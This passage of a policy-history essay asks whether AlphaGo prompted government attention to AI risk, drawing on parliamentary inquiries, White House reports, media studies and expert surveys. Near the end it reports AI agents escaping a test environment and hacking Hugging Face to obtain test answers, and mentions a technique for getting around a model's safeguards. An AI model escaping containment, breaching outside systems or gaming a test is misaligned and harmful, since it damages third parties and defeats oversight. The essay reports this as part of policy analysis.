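Five of the eleven mentions are in notes on a visit to DeepMind's London office in June 2016, where the MPs met two of the company's founders, Hassabis and Suleyman. DeepMind also stated in its written evidence that many people had considered Go a "grand challenge", and admitted that AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. The MPs used that admission to show how narrow AI still was. The introduction, read alone, might suggest that the match had prompted the inquiry, because it moves from Alan Turing's hopes for chess-playing machines to Lee's defeat, which the MPs called a watershed. They also called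 Lee the reigning world champion, although Ke Jie was ranked above him.

AlphaGo did add an example to the argument about transparency. The program could not explain the move that had startled the commentators in Seoul. The MPs accepted that this hardly matters in a board game, but a patient might reasonably want a reason for a diagnosis. They took the example from the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. People close to an AI-risk group were using AlphaGo to explain an existing concern to politicians, as the audience explanation would predict.

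The MPs also quoted FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt as saying that nobody really knew how the machine was better than the best human player. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that he was repeating a remark by an earlier witness, Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Muggleton had complained that after the world's top Go player lost, only the human could explain what had happened. The example evidently appealed to witnesses with quite different worries about AI.

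### The AI-risk groups in Parliament

FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project proposed, in a joint submission to the inquiry, a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's group on machine learning, also praised the Warnock commission, because a permanent regulator had followed it. He contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where he thought scientists had consulted the public too late.

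The MPs recommended something similar, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. It would draw up principles for AI and advise on any regulation needed to limit its progress. They thought it was too soon for general rules. The AI-risk groups were not the only influence on this proposal, since the MPs also cited the charity Nesta's February 2016 call for a "Machine Intelligence Commission".

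At the first hearing, on 24 May 2016, Blackwood began with Elon Musk's 2014 remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". She did not mention AlphaGo, although its match had ended ten weeks earlier. Jennings replied that general AI was an extremely long way off. Later in the session, after another MP raised the *Terminator* films, Blackwood asked to return from "the apocalyptic abyss".

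Cotton-Barratt, who testified next, was more willing to discuss it. He told the MPs that AI researchers in several surveys had, on average, given a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work in AI may be optimistic about it. He said legislators shouldn't try to settle the long-term questions yet, and he did not ask for a law against superintelligence. But he said that when they wrote rules for existing systems, they should consider whether the rules would still work if the systems became much more powerful. His reasons were that early arrangements tend to last and that other countries might copy Britain's.

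This was close to Bostrom's advice in 2014 to begin with modest steps, and Cotton-Barratt had found a way to present it to a committee mostly interested in jobs and driverless cars. He named FHI, CSER and the new Leverhulme centre at Cambridge as academic centres that studied the long-term effects of AI. All three existed or had won their funding before AlphaGo became public. British politicians who wanted advice therefore found groups already in place, partly because Musk's money had paid for a policy centre the previous summer.

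The MPs also referred to the groups' technical work. They mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics, which would let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to resist. One of the academics was FHI's Stuart Armstrong, who had helped devise the 2013 race model. The MPs also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper whose authors included all three of Karnofsky's technical advisers. The MPs treated both projects as engineering, under the heading of checking that systems work as intended.

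### The Lords and "mundane" risks

In June 2017, fifteen months after the Seoul match, the House of Lords appointed its own committee on AI. FHI, CSER and DeepMind again gave evidence. By then there were so many reasons to study AI that the timing does little to show which of them prompted the inquiry. The committee reported in April 2018. It had considered the prospect of superintelligent machines but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", according to a passage quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

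The peers were mainly interested in bias, privacy and the market power of a few technology companies. They wanted a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them, and they thought existing regulators could manage the rest. Ritchie and colleagues describe a division that lasted for years, in which the AI safety movement focused on severe harm from future systems while legislators focused on current ones. They wrote their history at GovAI, which was on one side of this division, but the peers' statements support their account.

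FHI and CSER had access to Parliament but did not persuade it to share their priorities, and the AlphaGo match did not lead it to adopt them either. This counts against any version of the trigger explanation in which politicians watched the match, became afraid of superintelligence and went looking for experts.

In November 2017, before the peers reported, the government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in its industrial strategy, as it later reminded them. It also announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that month. Belfield writes that people in the AI community had proposed the centre and lobbied for it. The peers wanted Britain to host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but the government did not hold one until 2023, at Bletchley Park, after ChatGPT had made the risks of advanced AI a much more common subject for ministers.

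### The White House workshops

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops, which Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took as a sign that AI had become a prominent topic. Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer, wrote that "a series of breakthroughs in the research community and industry" had recently increased momentum and investment, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. AlphaGo was presumably one of these breakthroughs, but Felten's explanation would fit ImageNet and speech recognition equally well.

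The first workshop took place in Seattle three weeks after the announcement, on the same day as the Commons hearing. A university law school and its technology policy lab co-hosted it, and the speakers included White House officials and professors from several universities. Organising such an event would normally take more than three weeks, so the planning probably began before the announcement. It is unclear whether it began before the Seoul match, or before the January news. AlphaGo could more easily have triggered this process than the other two Western processes that began in 2015 and 2016, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

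Felten expected AI to create some jobs and eliminate others, and warned that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways" while people increasingly relied on them to advise decisions and run machinery. These concerns gave the AI-risk groups a good opportunity to take part, but they were not prominent at the start. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) names ten speakers at the Seattle workshop, mostly lawyers, computer scientists and officials, and none from an AI-risk group. A later workshop, in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control, which was much closer to the groups' subject.

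The White House also asked the public for comments in June. Felten and Lyons (2016) reported 161 responses from academics, companies, non-profit organisations and private individuals. One came from MIRI, whose programme was still entirely technical. Responding didn't require MIRI to change its priorities, because it had been making its arguments for years and could now make them to the government with little effort.

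Two reports followed in October 2016, one a plan for federal research and the other on policy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy report, concluded that AI should be open and understandable and that its operation should "remain consistent with human values and aspirations", according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In it, officials used the falling error rate in the ImageNet contest to show how quickly AI was improving. This only weakly supports the early-results explanation, because the officials were choosing an illustration.

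"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 White House report, discussed superintelligence directly and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy, because the government ought to do much the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the more distant ones. An AI-risk researcher could accept the recommendation on research but would object that some preparations, such as an agreement to avoid a race, have no equivalent among present-day problems.

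The officials also recommended that the government watch for AI milestones at home and abroad and report them to senior leaders. Dafoe was soon looking for "canaries" in much the same way. AlphaGo shows why a government might want to track milestones, but the officials treated them as something to prepare for rather than a reason to act already.

| Process | Earliest dated step | AlphaGo public yet? | Stated reason |
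|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution | Working group, January 2015 | No | Growth of robotics and gaps in liability law |
| Commons inquiry | Evidence check, open by 6 January 2016 (inquiry from 22 March) | No (yes for the inquiry) | The government could not explain its AI policy |
| White House workshops | Announcement, 3 May 2016 | Yes | Recent breakthroughs and investment |
| Lords inquiry | Appointment, June 2017 | Yes | Economic, ethical and social effects of AI |

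### China's plan and the American security debate

AlphaGo may have affected the US government more through China's response than directly. Ritchie and colleagues write that its success helped drive Chinese investment and gave impetus to the national plan of July 2017. However, they rely on the same New York Times report as Ding, so their account is not independent evidence. If AlphaGo only sped up a policy that China was already preparing, it was only partly responsible for any effects that policy had in the United States.

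In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, dates he took from the Chinese plan. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chair and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work as vice-chair. The commission's final report in 2021 warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and called for a national effort to win the race. It also discussed export controls on technology that China might use for military purposes and recommended caution about regulating AI at home.

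Some of this interest predated the Chinese plan. Robert Work had been promoting AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon since 2014, as part of a strategy to keep America's military lead over China and Russia. The plan gave people like him a much stronger argument, because they could now quote a rival government's own targets and dates. In Kingdon's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs who already had a solution, and the plan was a better focusing event for them than AlphaGo's matches.

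The AI-risk groups also benefited. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, officials in Washington wanted the expertise on China and AI that the new centre offered. Its director, Jason Matheny, served on Schmidt's commission. But the officials wanted to stay ahead, and in the 2013 race model, competition to be first could lead developers to skimp on safety. People from the AI-risk groups finally had an audience in the American government, and now had to persuade it that winning the race might not be safe.

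## Media coverage, public opinion and expert forecasts

If AlphaGo created the audience that AI-risk groups found in Western governments, attention to AI should have jumped in early 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that AI became prominent suddenly after the Seoul match and that reporters asked researchers about everything from self-driving cars to the future of the human race, but it gives no figures. Quantitative studies suggest that interest in AI, worry about AI and expectations of when advanced AI would arrive changed at different times.

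### Three decades of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles, from January 1986 to May 2016, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list that included better healthcare and humans losing control of AI. A hope or fear counted if at least one worker ticked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about four in five of the ticks were right. Requiring two ticks would have removed the errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases.

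AI's share of the newspaper's articles began to climb steeply in late 2009, three years before AlexNet's win and more than six years before AlphaGo became public. Fast wrote in HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that by 2016 the share was over four times as high as in 2009. The cause is unclear. Fast and Horvitz mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting where computer scientists discussed whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz and Bart Selman had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so Horvitz knew about it first-hand but may have overestimated its importance.

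Fear of losing control of AI grew too, and its share of AI articles in recent years was more than triple its level in the 1980s. This trend rests on only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Opgenhaffen, of KU Leuven in Belgium, and co-authors also found more optimism than pessimism in the New York Times and the Washington Post up to 2020.

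The study can't isolate AlphaGo's effect, because its data stop two months after the Seoul match and are grouped by year. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Talk of losing control became more common there too, but the posts all predate AlphaGo's announcement, so AlphaGo can't have caused the increase.

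### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The warnings from Bostrom, Hawking and Musk are a more likely cause of the later part of that increase. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind, and Musk called it humanity's biggest existential threat. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 New York Times article about what worried "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking", and list "doomsday" among the keywords most associated with AI coverage in 2010–2015. They also cite a report of Musk's 2014 warning as an example of people asking governments to regulate AI. Public debate therefore already included both fear of AI and calls for regulation.

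American newspapers also wrote much more about AI in 2015. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found 2,485 articles that mentioned AI in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They analysed a sample of 399, drawn from each year in proportion to that year's total, so the sample's yearly size is a good guide to how coverage grew. The sizes below are calculated from the percentages they give for each year's main topics.

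| Year | Articles in sample | Compared with previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 0.9 times |
| 2014 | 10 | 1.3 times |
| 2015 | 24 | 2.4 times |
| 2016 | 67 | 2.8 times |
| 2017 | 123 | 1.8 times |
| 2018, to 16 September | 142 | 1.2 times |

Coverage of AI more than doubled in 2015, before outsiders knew about AlphaGo. It grew slightly faster in 2016. The AlphaGo match that March may have contributed, but a one-week event can't explain why coverage kept growing for two more years. Business was the main topic in most years. Ethics appeared in 8.1% of the sampled articles in 2017 and 26.8% in 2018. Articles about AI as a threat also reached their highest share in 2018, so if AlphaGo made American journalists more worried, the effect took two years to appear.

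The only British poll from the time of the match, by the British Science Association, found that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity, the outcome that worried the AI-risk groups. Conn reported the results a week after the last game. The survey came out at about the time the match ended, so most people had presumably answered before they knew who won. The same poll had no earlier round, so it cannot show whether AlphaGo had increased the 36% figure.

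### Searches, comments and viewers in Asia

The best evidence that AlphaGo itself had an effect comes from internet searches. AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, which summarises a working paper by Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling, compares countries where many people searched Google for AlphaGo with countries where few did. Searches for AI rose sharply at the time of the Seoul match in the first group but not in the second, and searches for machine learning followed a similar pattern. The comparison is useful because anything else that raised interest in AI worldwide that month should have affected both groups.

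A spike in searches could mean only that viewers of a Go match wanted to know what the program was. Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling infer a longer effect because four of the five places where people later searched most for AI were in East Asia. But East Asian countries also have large electronics industries and might have ranked highly without AlphaGo. Go is much less popular in Britain and the United States, where the AI-risk groups were based, so the search data fit President Park's quick announcement better than anything that happened in Oxford.

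Korean newspapers kept covering the match for years. *How Does the Media Deal with Artificial Intelligence?* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2022) sorted Korean and American news articles about AI by topic. The AlphaGo match was one of seven main topics in Korea but not a main topic in the United States, where reporters wrote more about jobs, fake news and the struggle for technological dominance.

People could be interested in AlphaGo without fearing AI. In *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence on Social Media*, Lee Sang Won, Choi and colleagues (2018) collected 171,454 readers' comments from 11 periods in 2016 and 2017 when Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, carried unusually many stories about AI. They used a neural network to assign each comment one of seven emotions. On 28 January 2016, when the news was that Lee Sedol would play AlphaGo,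 sadness and fear were rare, and the other emotions were about equally common. During the match, happiness and anger increased, and many of the comments were messages of support for Lee Sedol. Anger declined over the next two years.

The program that sorted the Korean comments was about 74% accurate on test data and tended to mistake satire for happiness, so the exact proportions are doubtful. People may also joke in public about things that frighten them. *Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews with 22 people about the match, who spoke of AlphaGo as if it were comparable to a human and dreaded that it might become a threat to their existence. Interviews are better at finding this kind of unease, but 22 people are too few to show how common it was. Neither study has a measurement from before 2016.

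The worries in the Korean press were mostly practical. *신문기사에 나타난 인공지능 담론에 대한 주제범주 분석*, a study of 525 articles published in two daily newspapers between January 2016 and June 2017, identifies the main problems as disappearing jobs, errors and misuse of AI, and the need to reform education. Maeng (2018) argues in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* that the match had more influence because people connected it with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan the World Economic Forum had promoted shortly before. Both phrases were vague enough for people with different aims to use them in support of AI.

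There is less evidence from China, partly because few people there use Google. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* compares 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018 on the website of the official People's Daily and on the social network WeChat. The researchers expected WeChat to challenge the official view but found that companies and political figures dominated the discussion on both. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as harmless. Chinese television did not show AlphaGo's first game against Ke Jie in May 2017, and newspaper reports of it were brief. This limited coverage makes it harder to believe Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Ke's defeat helped to start a national craze, though many people could have followed the match on social media.

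DeepMind's own measure of public interest is the Seoul match's audience, which Hassabis put at over 200 million without giving a source or method. Google put the Chinese online audience alone at 60 million. Such totals may include people who watched for only a minute or count the same person more than once. They also don't distinguish Go fans from people wondering about the future of humanity, or show what viewers thought before or after the match.

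Even an accurate audience figure would not show whether AlphaGo brought people into AI policy, because a large audience could have had no effect on the policy turn. If one viewer in ten million had decided to work on AI policy, no poll would have detected it, but the field would have gained 20 people, four times GovAI's full-time research staff in 2018.

### Two surveys of researchers

Before AlphaGo, AI-risk groups had already begun to survey experts about when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Müller and Bostrom published a short report of a 2012–2013 survey in 2014 and a longer one, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo. Both surveys asked about "high-level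 machine intelligence" but defined it differently.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 170 of 549 (31%), from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited AI authors | 352 of 1,634 (21%) authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 |
| Definition | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
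| 10% chance | 2022 | 2025 |
| 50% chance | 2040 | 2061 |
| Forecast for Go | None | An even chance within 17.6 years of beating the best players after only as many practice games as they have played |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean of 18% | Median of 5% |

The surveys don't show that experts became less worried about advanced AI or expected it later after AlphaGo won, which would have been an odd reaction to a milestone that had supposedly arrived early. Experts appear less worried in the later survey, and their forecasts are about twenty years later, but Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard for advanced AI and expected it to produce later dates. The earlier standard was a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, which could still be worse than the best surgeon.

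The two research teams also asked different people. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where most participants thought the field should pursue it directly. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many were sceptical of grand claims. The 29 most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance, ten years later than the whole group. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

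Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues put this question to some respondents but asked others for the chance within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two forms should give the same answer, but the first produced earlier dates, and Grace and colleagues averaged them. They also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which is nearly the same as their definition of high-level machine intelligence. Those researchers gave an even chance of this in 122 years, compared with 45 years for the original question. Since a change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, comparing two differently worded surveys can't show how one Go match affected forecasts.

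The figures for extremely bad outcomes have a similar problem. A few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without moving the median, so the fall from a mean of 18% to a median of 5% does not measure a change in opinion. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a mean of only 8%. Grace and colleagues gave "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad outcome, while Müller and Bostrom used the term "existential catastrophe".

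In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. AlphaGo may not explain this gap, even though East Asia had paid far more attention to the match. Many of the Asian respondents worked elsewhere by then, and nobody had asked them in 2015, so the gap may be older than AlphaGo.

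In his comments on the earlier survey, conducted in 2012–2013, Selman wrote that AI progress appeared to be speeding up and that policymakers would have to respond. The comments, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, cited Watson and self-driving cars. He made a similar point about the pace of progress to Conn after AlphaGo's first win in Seoul. Asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 39.6% of survey respondents chose neural networks and 47.9% chose cognitive science. AlexNet had won its contest only months earlier and evidently had not yet persuaded most respondents that neural networks were the obvious route.

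In Grace and colleagues' mid-2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Their median career was six years, so the second half roughly covered 2013 to 2016 and included many deep-learning successes besides AlphaGo. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. After reading part of Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI, 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in their field.

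AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the date for an even chance was about 2060, almost the same as in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and in 2023 the date was 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome remained 5%. Experts' forecasts can therefore change quickly, and asking the same question in 2015 and 2016 could have shown whether AlphaGo changed them.

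### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

People might have shortened their timelines after AlphaGo if it came much sooner than they expected. In 2026 Hassabis repeated DeepMind's claim that it came a decade early, and Conn wrote in March 2016 that a few months before, most AI researchers would have said such a win was about a decade away. In Korea, Kim, An and Chu noted before the Seoul match that people had expected to stay ahead of machines at Go for some time. All of them were summarizing opinion after they knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and neither expert survey asked about Go beforehand, so Bostrom's 2014 forecast remains the strongest evidence that AlphaGo came sooner than expected.

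Brundage takes the opposing view that AlphaGo roughly fitted the trend once its hardware and the effort behind it are counted. Yamashita's accurate forecast supports this view, but Brundage chose that forecast after the result was known, and if enough people make predictions, someone will usually be close. Yamashita and Bostrom gave dates almost ten years apart, so a careful person evidently could not predict when the win would come from the trend alone.

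Both sides may be right about different trends. Projecting Go strength by date assumes that programmers' budgets keep growing at about the usual rate. A company that suddenly spends far more can reach a level years ahead of the projection, even if each extra processor or researcher adds only as much strength as before. AlphaGo then looks early for its date but not for the amount spent on it. Its methods still explain some of its strength, since combining neural networks with search made the extra hardware more useful.

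In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The 42 people who answered the Go question thought a program limited to a human's number of games would need another 17.6 years for an even chance of beating the best players. They apparently considered learning Go as efficiently as a person much harder than the problem DeepMind had solved.

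AlphaGo therefore arrived several years before many informed people expected it, although a full decade is probably an exaggeration. Specialists who followed Go programs closely should have been the least surprised, and people like Dafoe, who were interested in AI but followed it from a distance, should have been more surprised.

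## Comparison with other publicised AI results

No one can observe how 2016 would have gone without AlphaGo, so the nearest substitute is to look at what followed other publicised AI results. If publicity alone makes people act on AI risk, earlier famous results should have had that effect too. If publicity works only where organisations already have proposals, an equally famous result should have little effect in a year without them.

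For the two cases from 2026, the last column covers only the months up to early December.

| Result | Public visibility | Surprise to experts | AI-risk groups with proposals | Government action within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | High | Low | None | None known on AI risk |
| Watson, 2011 | High, mainly in the US | Modest | A few writers | None known on AI risk |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Low | High | A few writers | Very little |
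| AlphaGo, 2016 | Highest in East Asia | High, but lower among people who followed Go programs | Small groups with new funding | Industrial plans in Korea and China, inquiries in the West |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Very high | High | Established groups, with allies in companies | Bletchley summit, safety institutes, US order, additions to EU law |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Moderate, since few people could use it | Moderate | Many | Meetings with banks, US order, temporary ban |
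| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | High | Researchers had foreseen this kind of behaviour | Many | Bills, a Senate hearing, a state lawsuit |

### Deep Blue, Watson and ImageNet

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, with press coverage around the world. The result probably astonished few specialists, because chess programs had been improving for decades and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version only 4–2 the year before. No government is known to have acted on AI risk as a result. No organisation existed to press for such action either, since the Singularity Institute was not founded until 2000.

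Deep Blue's design may also explain the lack of a response. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips made for chess, so a thoughtful minister had little reason to expect it to do anything else.

Dafoe followed both Deep Blue's match and AlphaGo's, but only AlphaGo's led him to write to Bostrom. Go was his chosen test, but he also could not have written to FHI in 1997, because it did not open until 2005.

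IBM's Watson beat two former *Jeopardy!* champions on American television in February 2011. One of them, Ken Jennings, joked in his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", and most viewers presumably did not take the danger seriously either. The Singularity Institute and FHI already existed, and Shulman and Armstrong published their abstract on arms control two months later, but no policy on AI risk followed. MIRI narrowed its programme to mathematics in 2013.

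A large audience and a few written proposals were therefore not enough. The proposals were for agreements between rival powers, and hardly anyone was paid to develop them into something an official could use. Watson may also have been the wrong kind of result, because it had not impressed academic researchers enough to make Karnofsky's list in 2016.

AlexNet, by contrast, was a decisive result for specialists that few other people noticed. Companies responded within months by hiring researchers, while governments did almost nothing. States agreed to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons about a year after AlexNet's win, but the talks have no obvious connection to image recognition. The same caution applies to everything in the table's last column, since an event can follow a result without being a response to it.

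### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to Ritchie and colleagues. While AlphaGo's audience had watched it beat an expert at Go, ChatGPT's users could try it on many different tasks, including their own work.

The British government's first response resembled Korea's in 2016. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on such models and that Britain could become an AI superpower. They also announced £100 million for a taskforce to give the country its own AI capabilities.

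The government's position changed over the next three months. Around the time of the white paper, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk, Stuart Russell and the executive director of CSER signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The same month, all three met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

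Sunak announced the summit in June. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed FLI's letter, in charge of it.

This sequence is good evidence that publicity alone was not enough to change policy. ChatGPT had been famous for months when ministers published a policy that it had hardly affected, and they acted only after people with a specific worry and a specific request reached them. There are other possible explanations for the timing. White papers take a long time to draft, GPT-4 came out only that March, and Geoffrey Hinton also drew attention that spring when he resigned from Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The people who reached Sunak included company executives as well as campaigners, and the two groups had become closely connected by then. Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had been one of Karnofsky's three technical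 advisers in 2016.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-nine signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that noted particular risks from the most advanced AI. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models, and the United States set up its own institute. At about the same time, President Biden ordered developers of systems more advanced than any then existing to report their training runs and safety tests.

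Other policies from the period began before ChatGPT. The European Commission outlined its approach to AI in a February 2020 white paper. After ChatGPT, legislators added duties for general-purpose AI and proposed further rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. ChatGPT thus changed the contents of a law already in preparation, much as AlphaGo probably enlarged a Korean programme. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that officials may have anticipated the release, but this is a guess.

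Even in this case, governments mostly chose testing, reporting and declarations over limits on development. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the safety commitments companies made at the next summit, in South Korea in 2024, were voluntary.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, warning that it might help people carry out cyberattacks. The company gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access so they could test their own products first (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

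In late March, before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of America's largest banks on the day of the announcement to make sure they were preparing. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday. None of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned a financial institution.

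Governments can act on a result that the public has barely seen if the developer tells them about it. DeepMind had presented AlphaGo as a triumph, whereas Anthropic presented its own product as a danger. Anthropic's warning might make officials more likely to worry, but a company can also gain from making its product sound powerful, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to test the accusation of hype. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them. In the heavily audited code of curl,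 a tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The 2026 result came seven months earlier than expected, whereas DeepMind claimed that AlphaGo came a decade early, and several years seems more realistic. Yet the American government responded much faster in 2026, so how far a result runs ahead of expectations is evidently a poor guide to what officials will do about it.

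Organisations with proposals were much easier to find than in 2016. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The British institute that grew out of the response to ChatGPT, now called the AI Security Institute, ran its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute had been measuring such abilities since 2023, so ministers did not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

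On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess new models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a major shift from a hands-off approach and wrote that Mythos had partly inspired an earlier version that Trump had backed away from. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the signed version kept early access voluntary and ruled out interpreting the order as a licensing requirement.

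Ten days later the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everybody. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos to some trusted American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

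### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's later allegation that the attack involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, which was modest damage for an attack of that size.

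People in the AI-risk groups had expected something like this. In 2016, Karnofsky imagined a game-playing AI that cheated on its score. Agents that break into another company to pass a test are behaving in much the same way, except that the victim is outside the laboratory.

The political response began almost at once. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that a new bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors probably had the idea ready, as Kingdon's model would suggest, since two days is little time to develop one from nothing. By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken out of tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In early September a Democrat and a Republican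 proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

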